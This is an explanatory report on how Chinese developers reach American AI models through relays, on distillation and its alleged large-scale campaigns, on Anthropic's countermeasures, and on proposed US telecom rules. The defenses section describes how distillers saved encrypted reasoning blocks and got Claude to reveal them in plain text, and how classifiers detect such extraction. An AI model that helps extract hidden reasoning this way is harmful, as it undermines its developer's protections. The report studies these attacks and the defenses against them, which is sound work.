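Chainalysis surveyed 100 services that sell access to American models and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. The firm sells software for tracing cryptocurrency and would benefit if governments saw such payments as a security problem. The figure also doesn't show how much of the services' revenue comes from cryptocurrency, since a service that accepts it can still take nearly all its revenue through WeChat or Alipay, the usual payment apps in China.

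Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspected of having Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models. The increase could come from programmers eager to try a new model or from laboratories that want to copy it, and the firm acknowledges that it cannot confirm the cause from its data.

Reports about individual sellers are harder to generalize from. IANS reports that as many as six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building resold access to AI models, and that tens of thousands of such businesses reportedly operate nationwide. Feldman and colleagues describe a similar building with about six resellers. Both articles draw on reporting by The Information, so neither independently confirms the other.

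### Closing accounts

Anthropic stepped up enforcement in mid-2026. It blocked payment cards issued in China and suspicious internet addresses, and from late June it closed many accounts without warning, 凤凰网 reports. Customers whom Anthropic judged to have broken its rules got no refund, and few won an appeal. The article gives no figures for how many accounts were closed, or how many by mistake.

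Anthropic's business terms also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. During the dispute over Fable in June, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect information about citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the government's letter. Legitimate customers may object to giving Anthropic their passport numbers.

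These checks also inconvenience many people who are not trying to evade the bans. OpenAI warns that travelers may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, and that some may still see errors after they return home. Clearing the browser's stored data can fix those errors.

American AI companies have often treated Hong Kong like mainland China, although its residents can generally use foreign websites that the mainland blocks. The companies have not publicly explained their restrictions in the city, but observers suspect that policy risks are a major reason, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). In March 2026 Google announced that it would open the Gemini web app to everyone in Hong Kong.

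Developers in Hong Kong have had a harder time than people who just want a chatbot. In *Is Hong Kong workspace account being discriminated for using AI?*, a post on Google's developer forum, Debbie_Lum complained of being unable to use AI Studio despite joining Google's paid office service for that purpose. Google suggested using Gemini through Vertex AI, as it does in its list of regions. That gives businesses a legitimate alternative, but a student may not want to set up a cloud account to try a model.

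Closing an account also harms a relay less than an honest customer. The relay's operator expects to lose accounts and can buy more in bulk, while the honest customer may lose a subscription and have to find another supplier. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions on named companies and countries stay the same while the companies they target reorganize. It recommends policies that cover the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers.

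### The hidden check in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the user's own computer and can read and change files there. In mid-2026 a security researcher, Adnane Khan, found that versions released since April contained a check that Anthropic had not disclosed.

The check started when a user had set Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's, as a relay's customer would. The program then read the computer's time zone. If the zone was on its list, the program slightly changed the punctuation in a line that gave the model the date. A person would hardly notice the changes, but Anthropic's servers could detect them even after a relay had forwarded the request.

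An Anthropic employee confirmed the check, described it as an experiment from March and said the next version would remove it, according to 凤凰网.

A relay hides its customers' internet addresses, so Anthropic needed another clue. It had a practical reason to keep the marker secret, because a relay operator who knew about it could easily have removed it. The check did not apply to users who connected to Anthropic directly.

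But many companies send their employees' requests through their own server to track spending or keep records, so a different address doesn't prove that someone is using a relay. A time zone is also weak evidence of location, because a traveler's laptop may keep its home setting and anyone can change the time zone in seconds. Khan's discovery was especially awkward because users trust the program with their source code. If it secretly reports one fact about the computer, they have reason to wonder whether it reports others.

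In early July Alibaba told its employees to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude Code, by 10 July. Anthropic's rules already barred Alibaba from using them.

### Who counts as a user in China

"Access from China" can refer to where a person is, where a server is or who owns a company. The June 2026 letter also introduced a test based on citizenship. The table applies each test to four people who want to use Claude.

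| User | Ban by location | Ban by ownership | June 2026 letter, since withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineer in Singapore, at a Singaporean bank | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Chinese engineer in Singapore, at a Beijing company's subsidiary | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| German engineer in Shanghai, at a German company's office | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Canadian engineer in Toronto, at a Canadian company | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

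Neither of Anthropic's bans depends on citizenship, so a Chinese engineer at a Singaporean bank can use Claude. If the engineer moves to the Singapore office of a Beijing company, Anthropic bars the new employer. OpenAI's regional rule would not stop that office from using ChatGPT, because Singapore is a supported country. In July 2026, Anthropic described itself as the only leading AI company that explicitly refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms abroad.

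The Shanghai office is not covered by the ownership ban, because its parent is German, but its employees are in an unsupported region. Suppose the parent runs an internal assistant on a server in Frankfurt that sends questions to Claude. Anthropic receives the requests from Germany, but its terms apply the regional ban to a customer's users as well as to the customer, so the company breaks them if it lets employees in Shanghai use the assistant. An employee in Frankfurt who emails a Claude-written report to Shanghai seems less likely to break the terms, because they give customers ownership of Claude's answers and reading a report is not the same as using the service.

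Automatic location checks can block users in supported countries and might let through users in China. In *API Access Issue from Server in Hong Kong*, Baptiste_Richetin described using the Gemini API from France through a server in Hong Kong and getting an error that the user's location was not supported. A relay in Germany with customers in Shanghai could pass the same check, since its requests would come from a supported country. It could also fail, as another user in the discussion reported getting the same error even though all their traffic came from Germany.

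## Distillation: training on the answers of American models

Chinese developers with access to American models can also use them for distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the answers of another (the teacher).

### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described the standard method of distillation in 2015. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and those probabilities hold more information than the correct answer alone. After "The capital of Australia is", a good teacher model might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. A student model trained on all three numbers also learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

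The teacher first computes a score zᵢ for each token i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, so the student can learn more from the unlikely tokens. The student's own probabilities, qᵢ, come from the same formula. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss:

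L = α × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−log q(correct token))

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second part is ordinary training on the correct token, at a temperature of 1. The weight α sets the balance between the two. A higher temperature weakens the first part's effect on the parameters, and multiplying that part by T² compensates.

Suppose the student gives the three cities probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, the sum in the first part is 0.60. It falls to its minimum of 0.38 when the student matches the teacher.

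An outsider can rarely use this method, because an API normally returns the text of an answer and at most a few of the probabilities behind it. The student therefore trains on the text, with a simpler loss:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token in position t of the teacher's answer. Developers train models on any text in the same way, but in this case another model wrote the text. A single answer of "Canberra" doesn't show what probability the teacher gave to "Sydney". If the developer asks the same question thousands of times, the share of each answer approaches the teacher's probability for it, but each answer costs money.

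Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can collect this reasoning along with the final answers. A student model trained on the reasoning can learn the method as well as the result. The teacher model can also grade the student's attempts, and training then rewards the attempts with the highest grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader in this way.

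Distillation produces a separate model, often of a different size and design, that can do some of the same things as the original. Stealing Claude's parameters, by contrast, would give the thief Claude itself. An Alibaba engineer who asks Claude to fix a program breaks Anthropic's regional rules, but this is distillation only if Alibaba trains a model on the answer. American companies also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, which they can do without anyone's permission and with access to the models' full output probabilities.

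### A worked example from 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The models worked through problems at length but showed users only a summary of their reasoning. Two months later, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described in *O1 Replication Journey* how they had distilled the models. They took olympiad-level mathematics problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, rewrite the existing solutions in longer, more detailed steps. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on these solutions to teach it the format, then on long solutions from OpenAI's reasoning model.

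*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, reports that the team tried to get the hidden reasoning by prompting o1-mini to expand its own summaries.

The student model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its teacher, o1-mini, solved 21. The paper's title says the student surpassed o1-preview, which solved 12, but a difference of one problem could easily be luck.

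In a second experiment, the team selected about 5,000 of the collected solutions and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini. It then trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages.

| Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of answers, first set of questions (Auto-J) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Expert ratings of answers, second set of questions (LIMA) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
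| Questions that contain a false assumption | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions in Chinese | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General factual questions in Chinese | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety (WildSafety) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The training examples were all about mathematics, but the model also gave better-organized answers on other subjects. It did not learn new facts, and its longer reasoning sometimes led it to invent things, including results from a search engine it could not use. One of three safety scores also fell noticeably, which the researchers attribute to the lack of safety-specific examples in the training data.

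The training itself took little computing power. Even if every example were 8,000 tokens long, one pass through all 10,750 would take about 26 hours of chip time on H100s. The models in the experiment are long out of date, but American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing much the same thing on a far larger scale.

### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

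TechInformed reports that OpenAI took its complaint to Congress on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. Anthropic published detailed figures 11 days later, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai start-up MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Euronext (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* notes that this was Anthropic's first accusation against a major Chinese conglomerate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, again gave higher figures and added Z.AI, the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime, which is best known for facial recognition.

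| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Not given | As above |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given | As above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |
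| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |

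The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals should not be added together. Exchange counts are also an imprecise measure, because a coding assistant may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task and many exchanges never become training examples. Z.AI, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text markers so that software could find it. Alibaba allegedly used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another.

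Moonshot allegedly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users of coding tools. The customers of both companies probably did not know. One request that DeepSeek forwarded exposed live passwords for a Russian government database, and one that Moonshot forwarded contained footage of a man under surveillance in Chengdu.

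Some companies could get Claude's answers without querying Claude themselves. SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from data vendors, which got them from apps and services that pass users' questions to Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own service of this kind. The service sold access only to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax wanted the users' conversations.

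The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, it says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun, another Shanghai start-up, have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The targets included Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude and GPT. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and explains how the companies disguised their requests. According to CyberInsider, the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

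Anthropic is well placed to count requests to its own servers. It linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It cannot directly observe a competitor's training runs, so its claims about which Qwen models learned from Claude are harder to check than its counts. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported chip controls on China. The advisory makes the claims more credible because intelligence agencies have other ways to learn what Chinese companies do, but some of its evidence may come from the American AI companies themselves. As Markovic reported, the outside researchers who counted relays could not tell whether the traffic they saw was distillation.

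### Replies, and what Chinese documents show

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's June letter. After a White House memo in April 2026 accused entities mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, Beijing warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to hold back Chinese AI (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

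Chinese officials were milder in private. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a meeting in Chengdu in July, where US Commerce Department officials warned that some of this collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

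For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents show that distillation has spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial work. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food delivery company, reported using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide a programming problem. They then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

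A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to an expensive question. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January also supports distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but government documents do not tell companies to distill American models.

These documents are better evidence that distillation is common than that the secret campaigns Anthropic describes took place. They openly name the teacher models, and most of the student models were small. A company that was training its flagship model on Claude's answers, obtained through thousands of false accounts, would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

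### How much distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer they gave.

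The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, says "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic similarly said in February that the advances depend on these capabilities "in significant part". Both claims are weaker than the official's "main reason".

Researchers can test part of the question by training the same student model in different ways. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 compared two methods on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and for a model of that size, imitating a stronger one worked much better than practice. One copy attempted problems and learned from its successes for more than 10,000 rounds, and averaged 47 percent on the 2024 AIME, while another, trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its own models, averaged 72.6 percent.

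Distillation can work with relatively few well-chosen examples. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reasoning that one of Google's Gemini models produced for 1,000 questions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the model's score on the AIME math exam from 27 to 50 percent. Training on 59,000 examples instead gave a score of 53 percent, only one more correct answer out of 30. The benefit of collecting more answers in a single field may therefore shrink quickly, although a developer that wants a model with many different skills still needs many examples.

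Anthropic ran a similar test on current models. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. Those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent, which is about 43 fewer tasks. The article gives no score for a student trained without Claude's help, so the result shows the value of the hidden reasoning better than the value of distillation as a whole.

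In the DeepSeek and Stanford experiments, the student was already a capable model that Alibaba had trained on trillions of tokens. Distillation cannot replace that initial training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had yielded 1,000 usable tokens, the total would be 151 billion, or about 1.5 percent of a training set of 10 trillion. That is very little for building a model from scratch but a lot for the later stage, where a model learns to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on these skills.

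A student model can surpass its teacher where a program can check the answers, although the Shanghai researchers argued that it never can. Suppose a teacher solves a problem 30 percent of the time. In eight attempts, it has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.7⁸). A developer who keeps only correct solutions can therefore train the student on better work than the teacher usually produces, and the student can then practice by itself. The limit is more serious for skills that no program can check. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

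None of these experiments compares a large Chinese model trained on Claude's answers with an identical one trained on the best Chinese model's answers, which is the comparison that would settle the dispute. DeepSeek's results show that a Chinese company can produce a useful teacher model, so the benefit of using Claude depends on how much better a teacher Claude is. Distillation probably explains a good deal of Chinese models' rapid improvement at programming and multi-step tasks. It explains much less about the underlying models, and the official offered no evidence that distillation matters more than everything else combined.

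### Defenses and what they cost customers

Companies that sell access to a model cannot hide its answers from customers, so their defenses against distillation focus on hiding its reasoning. Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next question so that Claude can continue from where it left off. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these blocks, placed them in new conversations and got Claude to write out their contents in plain text.

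Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the countermeasure. The API now returns an error if a block comes back with different instructions, tools or messages from those that produced it. This check applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. On several models, a block also works only in the account that created it or one linked to it, so a distiller who loses an account can no longer move its saved reasoning to a new one.

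Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are models that detect attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. When Claude Fable's classifiers flag a request as possible distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

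Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, a figure that refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic calls the evidence early and can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers can still train on final answers and summaries, and even the students that saw only summaries solved 71.8 percent of the programming tasks. But some outside evidence suggests that the defenses have had an effect. The Business Times reports that a person familiar with Z.AI partly blamed them for the delay of the company's next flagship model.

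Distillers can also move to a model with weaker protection. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Distillation using conversations bought from third parties is even harder to stop, because the questions came from real users and looked normal when they reached Claude.

Anthropic's measures against distillation also create problems for honest customers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, or add a tool halfway through. Both now cause errors for the affected accounts unless the developer changes the software. Developers can have the API drop the old reasoning instead, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, for which the customer pays. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, according to Anthropic. A company that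 sends a million requests a month could still have several hundred wrongly blocked, and it would be charged for them.

Anthropic also loses revenue by blocking distillers. 华尔街见闻 reports that the company turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. Distillers are paying customers, so an AI company earns more in the short run if it does nothing about them.

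### The law and pending measures

Distillation is lawful, but some ways of getting the answers are illegal, such as paying with stolen credit cards. CyberScoop describes the September advisory as accusing Chinese companies of "illegally" distilling American models, while Reuters says distillation is not illegal. Training a competing model on the answers breaks Anthropic's terms unless Anthropic has given permission, and OpenAI's terms contain a similar restriction with some exceptions. A company that buys saved conversations from a data vendor may never have accepted either set of terms.

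Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, which fits BIS's long-standing view that using software on someone else's server is not an export. Copyright offers little protection either, because Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of Claude's answers. Anthropic might have a better claim over the hidden reasoning, because it keeps this reasoning secret through encryption and the Chinese companies allegedly tricked Claude into revealing it.

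Several proposals would add penalties. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urges Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill on the theft of AI models, and asks the government to put the companies involved on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist. As of mid-October, the government had listed no Chinese model developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI was already on the list for other reasons. Listing a company would not by itself make Claude's answers a controlled export.

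Zhou also reports that Sacks has suggested the AI companies' own defenses could reduce the need for government action. Relying on those defenses would suit an administration that wants to avoid a broad ban on open-weight models, but it depends on every leading American company accepting the drawbacks Anthropic describes.

Other bills would shrink the American market for Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to ban models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, so an American company that distilled one of Alibaba's Qwen models could lose the Pentagon as a customer.

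## Internet connections between China and the United States

Chinese developers need an international internet connection to rent chips in Malaysia, query Claude or download published code from abroad. No US rule bars them from the internet itself. The closest measure is a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposal to limit how American carriers connect with certain Chinese carriers. The Chinese government restricts its developers' use of foreign websites far more than the US government does.

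"Restricting internet access" can refer to very different measures:

| Measure | Who imposes it | What a developer in Beijing loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a service | A government, through the networks in its country | One site or app, unless the developer gets round the block | China's block on ChatGPT |
| Refusing a customer | The company that runs the service | That company's service | Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies |
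| Cutting links between networks | Carriers, by choice or under government orders | One route, though traffic can often take another | The FCC's 2026 proposal |

### How networks connect

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Two networks exchange traffic through an arrangement called interconnection. Two large networks may agree to deliver traffic to each other's customers without payment, which is called peering. A smaller network usually pays a larger one to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Networks constantly announce to their neighbors which addresses they can reach, and routers use these announcements to choose a path. If a link fails, routers normally find another path within minutes.

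The link between a Chinese network and an American one is often a short cable between two machines in the same building. A carrier that wants to exchange traffic in Los Angeles rents space in a data center there and installs its own routers. Engineers call such a site a point of presence. China Telecom's American subsidiary told Congress in 2025 that it had ten of them in seven metropolitan areas.

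When a developer in Beijing downloads a file from California, the request typically goes to a Chinese state-owned carrier, crosses the Pacific by undersea cable and arrives at a point of presence on the West Coast. The FCC's proposal concerns the handover there from the Chinese carrier to an American network, which delivers the request to the server.

### The proposed ban on interconnection

Since 1999, every domestic carrier has had automatic permission to carry telecom traffic between US states. *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a proposal the FCC adopted on 30 April 2026, mainly proposes to end this permission for companies on the agency's Covered List, which names equipment and services that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The list includes Huawei and the American subsidiaries of China Mobile, China Telecom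 and China Unicom. An excluded company could still apply for an individual license.

The three carriers had already lost most of their licensed business. The FCC refused China Mobile's subsidiary an international license in 2019, then revoked the licenses of China Telecom's subsidiary in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022. Appeals courts upheld both revocations. But those licenses covered traditional telecom services, so the carriers kept their points of presence and went on selling internet connections, which need no such license. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr calls this an "unregulated end run", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don't Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026).

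A ban on interconnection would make the remaining equipment much less useful. The FCC asks whether it should stop American carriers from interconnecting with excluded companies that lack its approval, although press reports describe the ban as a firm proposal. It also asks whether the ban should cover any data center or point of presence that a listed company owns or operates, and whether to exempt particular sites. Shepardson (2026) reports that covering these facilities would effectively force the Chinese carriers to stop operating their US sites.

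The ban could also extend beyond the Covered List to companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". The FCC's definition of such companies includes any headquartered in China, so the ban could affect Alibaba, whose cloud business runs its own international network.

The FCC bases the ban mainly on section 201(b) of the Communications Act, which requires carriers' practices to be "just and reasonable". It tentatively concludes that connecting with a company it has excluded on security grounds is unreasonable. Section 251(a) obliges telecom carriers to interconnect with one another, but the FCC argues that a company without permission to operate is not a carrier for this purpose. It compares the ban to its robocall rules, which require carriers to stop accepting calls from a provider that the FCC has removed from its database.

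This reasoning is stronger for telephone calls than for internet traffic. Both sections deal with telecom carriers, and a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband internet access is not a telecom service. The FCC acknowledges that its licensing power does not generally cover internet-based services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless warns that the final rules could include internet connections, and that some traditional links between carriers also carry internet traffic. The FCC also asks whether it has the authority to forbid its license holders from dealing at all in the United States with the carriers it has already excluded.

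### Arguments over the ban

The security argument concerns spying and has little to do with AI. A network can record information about the traffic it carries, delay it or misroute it. The FCC cites earlier findings that China Telecom's network misrouted large amounts of traffic, including some from the US government, sometimes for months. The Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026), a bipartisan House report, adds that unusual routing coincided with known Chinese hacking campaigns. The timing does not show that the carriers helped the hackers, and misrouting can be accidental, but the carriers' equipment does give the Chinese state an opportunity to spy. FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), a think tank's filing, objects that companies the US government considers a threat still get automatic permission to operate.

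China Unicom's US subsidiary told the FCC that a blanket ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network and harm American companies that do business in China. China Telecom's subsidiary, which connects more than 30 American internet providers to China and nearby countries, warned that the ban would slow connections and raise cable costs. Both companies would lose customers under the ban, so their warnings need independent confirmation.

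American trade groups support excluding the Chinese carriers from telecom service but oppose a broad ban on interconnection. USTelecom, which represents AT&T and Verizon among others, argued that the ban could push traffic through "foreign or less accountable intermediaries" and leave American carriers knowing less about risky traffic, according to Qi. CTIA, the wireless industry association, said that banning indirect connections could cut the United States off from parts of the world. Groups representing cable companies and rural providers objected to having to investigate the hidden owners of every network they deal with.

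These predictions depend on what "interconnection" means, which USTelecom called the "threshold issue". If the ban covers only direct links, China Telecom can still reach the United States, at higher cost, by handing its traffic to a Japanese carrier in Tokyo, which passes it to an American one. If the ban also covers indirect links, the American carrier has to refuse Chinese traffic that arrives through Japan. Since a few state-controlled networks carry almost all of mainland China's international traffic, this broader ban could cut most ordinary connections between the two countries. China Unicom's warning of a fracture is plausible only if the ban covers indirect links.

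The first version would also do less for security. China Telecom would lose its equipment in American buildings, but it would still carry the Chinese end of each connection and could inspect the traffic there.

The ban was still a proposal in early December 2026. The deadline for replies to the first round of comments had passed in July. *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026) previews a December meeting whose leading items concern foreign satellite companies, radio spectrum and the ownership of broadcasters.

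*Small Agency, Big Reach* (Zhou, 2026) relays a Chinese institute's view that the White House likes to restrict Chinese technology through the FCC because this provokes Beijing less than Commerce Department measures do. That view gives one political reason to expect further FCC action, but Beijing's reaction to the FCC's next step suggests that this advantage is shrinking.

### The separate vote on phone numbers

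On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining US phone numbers directly for internet-based calls. The stated aim was to keep numbers away from "bad actors" behind illegal robocalls, according to The Straits Times' *China slams 'malicious' US ban on telecom firms' phone number access* (2026). China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington withdraw the decision and threatened countermeasures, according to Business Standard's *China opposes ban on Chinese telecoms' direct access to US phone numbers* (2026).

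This decision concerns the same carriers as the interconnection proposal, but it covers phone numbers, not the links between networks. A Chinese developer can still send the same data to the same servers. Chinese experts cited in *China urges US to revoke proposed telecom restrictions* (Zhang, 2026) say the direct financial effect should be limited even for the carriers.

### What an interconnection ban would do to AI developers

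A Beijing company that rents chips in Johor can send its traffic out of China on a Chinese carrier's lines and through Hong Kong and Singapore to Malaysia, without passing through the United States or using an American carrier. An interconnection ban would not block that route. If the neocloud renting out the chips bought its internet service from an American carrier, it might have to switch to another one. The ban could also divert traffic from the direct Pacific routes to the cables around Singapore, and the congestion could make the rented machines slightly harder to reach.

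The company's engineers could even avoid the ban by downloading American code to its machines in Johor, over a connection between Malaysia and the United States, and then copying it to Beijing.

A developer in Shanghai who downloads code directly from California would notice more. The speed of light in fiber-optic cable sets a minimum time for each exchange:

| Route from Shanghai to Los Angeles | Distance | Minimum round trip |
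|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10,400 km | 104 milliseconds |
| Through Tokyo | 10,600 km | 106 milliseconds |
| Through Singapore | 17,900 km | 179 milliseconds |

Real cables are longer than these straight-line distances, but the comparison still holds. A detour through Tokyo adds almost no delay, and even the Singapore route adds less than a tenth of a second. That may irritate someone typing commands on a distant machine, but the capacity of the connection matters much more for a large download. A 200-gigabyte open-weight model takes about four and a half hours to download at 100 megabits a second, and nine hours if congestion halves the speed. Many large American websites also keep copies of popular files on servers in Asia, so these downloads don't have to cross the Pacific.

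A ban on indirect links would be far more disruptive. The Shanghai developer would need a server in a third country to fetch the files and pass them on, much as a relay does for Claude. An AI company can arrange that in an afternoon, but families, exporters and universities would have more trouble. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, expects the proposals to significantly affect ordinary users' international internet service (*FCC proposes a comprehensive ban on listed entities providing telecommunications services*, 2026).

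### China's own restrictions

China filters traffic where it enters and leaves the country, using a system widely known as the Great Firewall, which operates without help from the United States. When a user asks for the address of a blocked site, the system can return a false one. It can also discard traffic to particular addresses, or break a connection when a blocked site's name appears in the opening exchange.

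Chinese rules from the 1990s require international traffic to pass through state-approved gateways, and police can fine people who use other channels. Companies can lease private international lines from the state-owned carriers for their own internal use. ByteDance or Alibaba can therefore lawfully connect to its Singapore office, while a student who wants to reach a blocked site usually has to use an unauthorized virtual private network (VPN). People who sell unauthorized VPNs can go to prison. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced one seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years for operating without a license.

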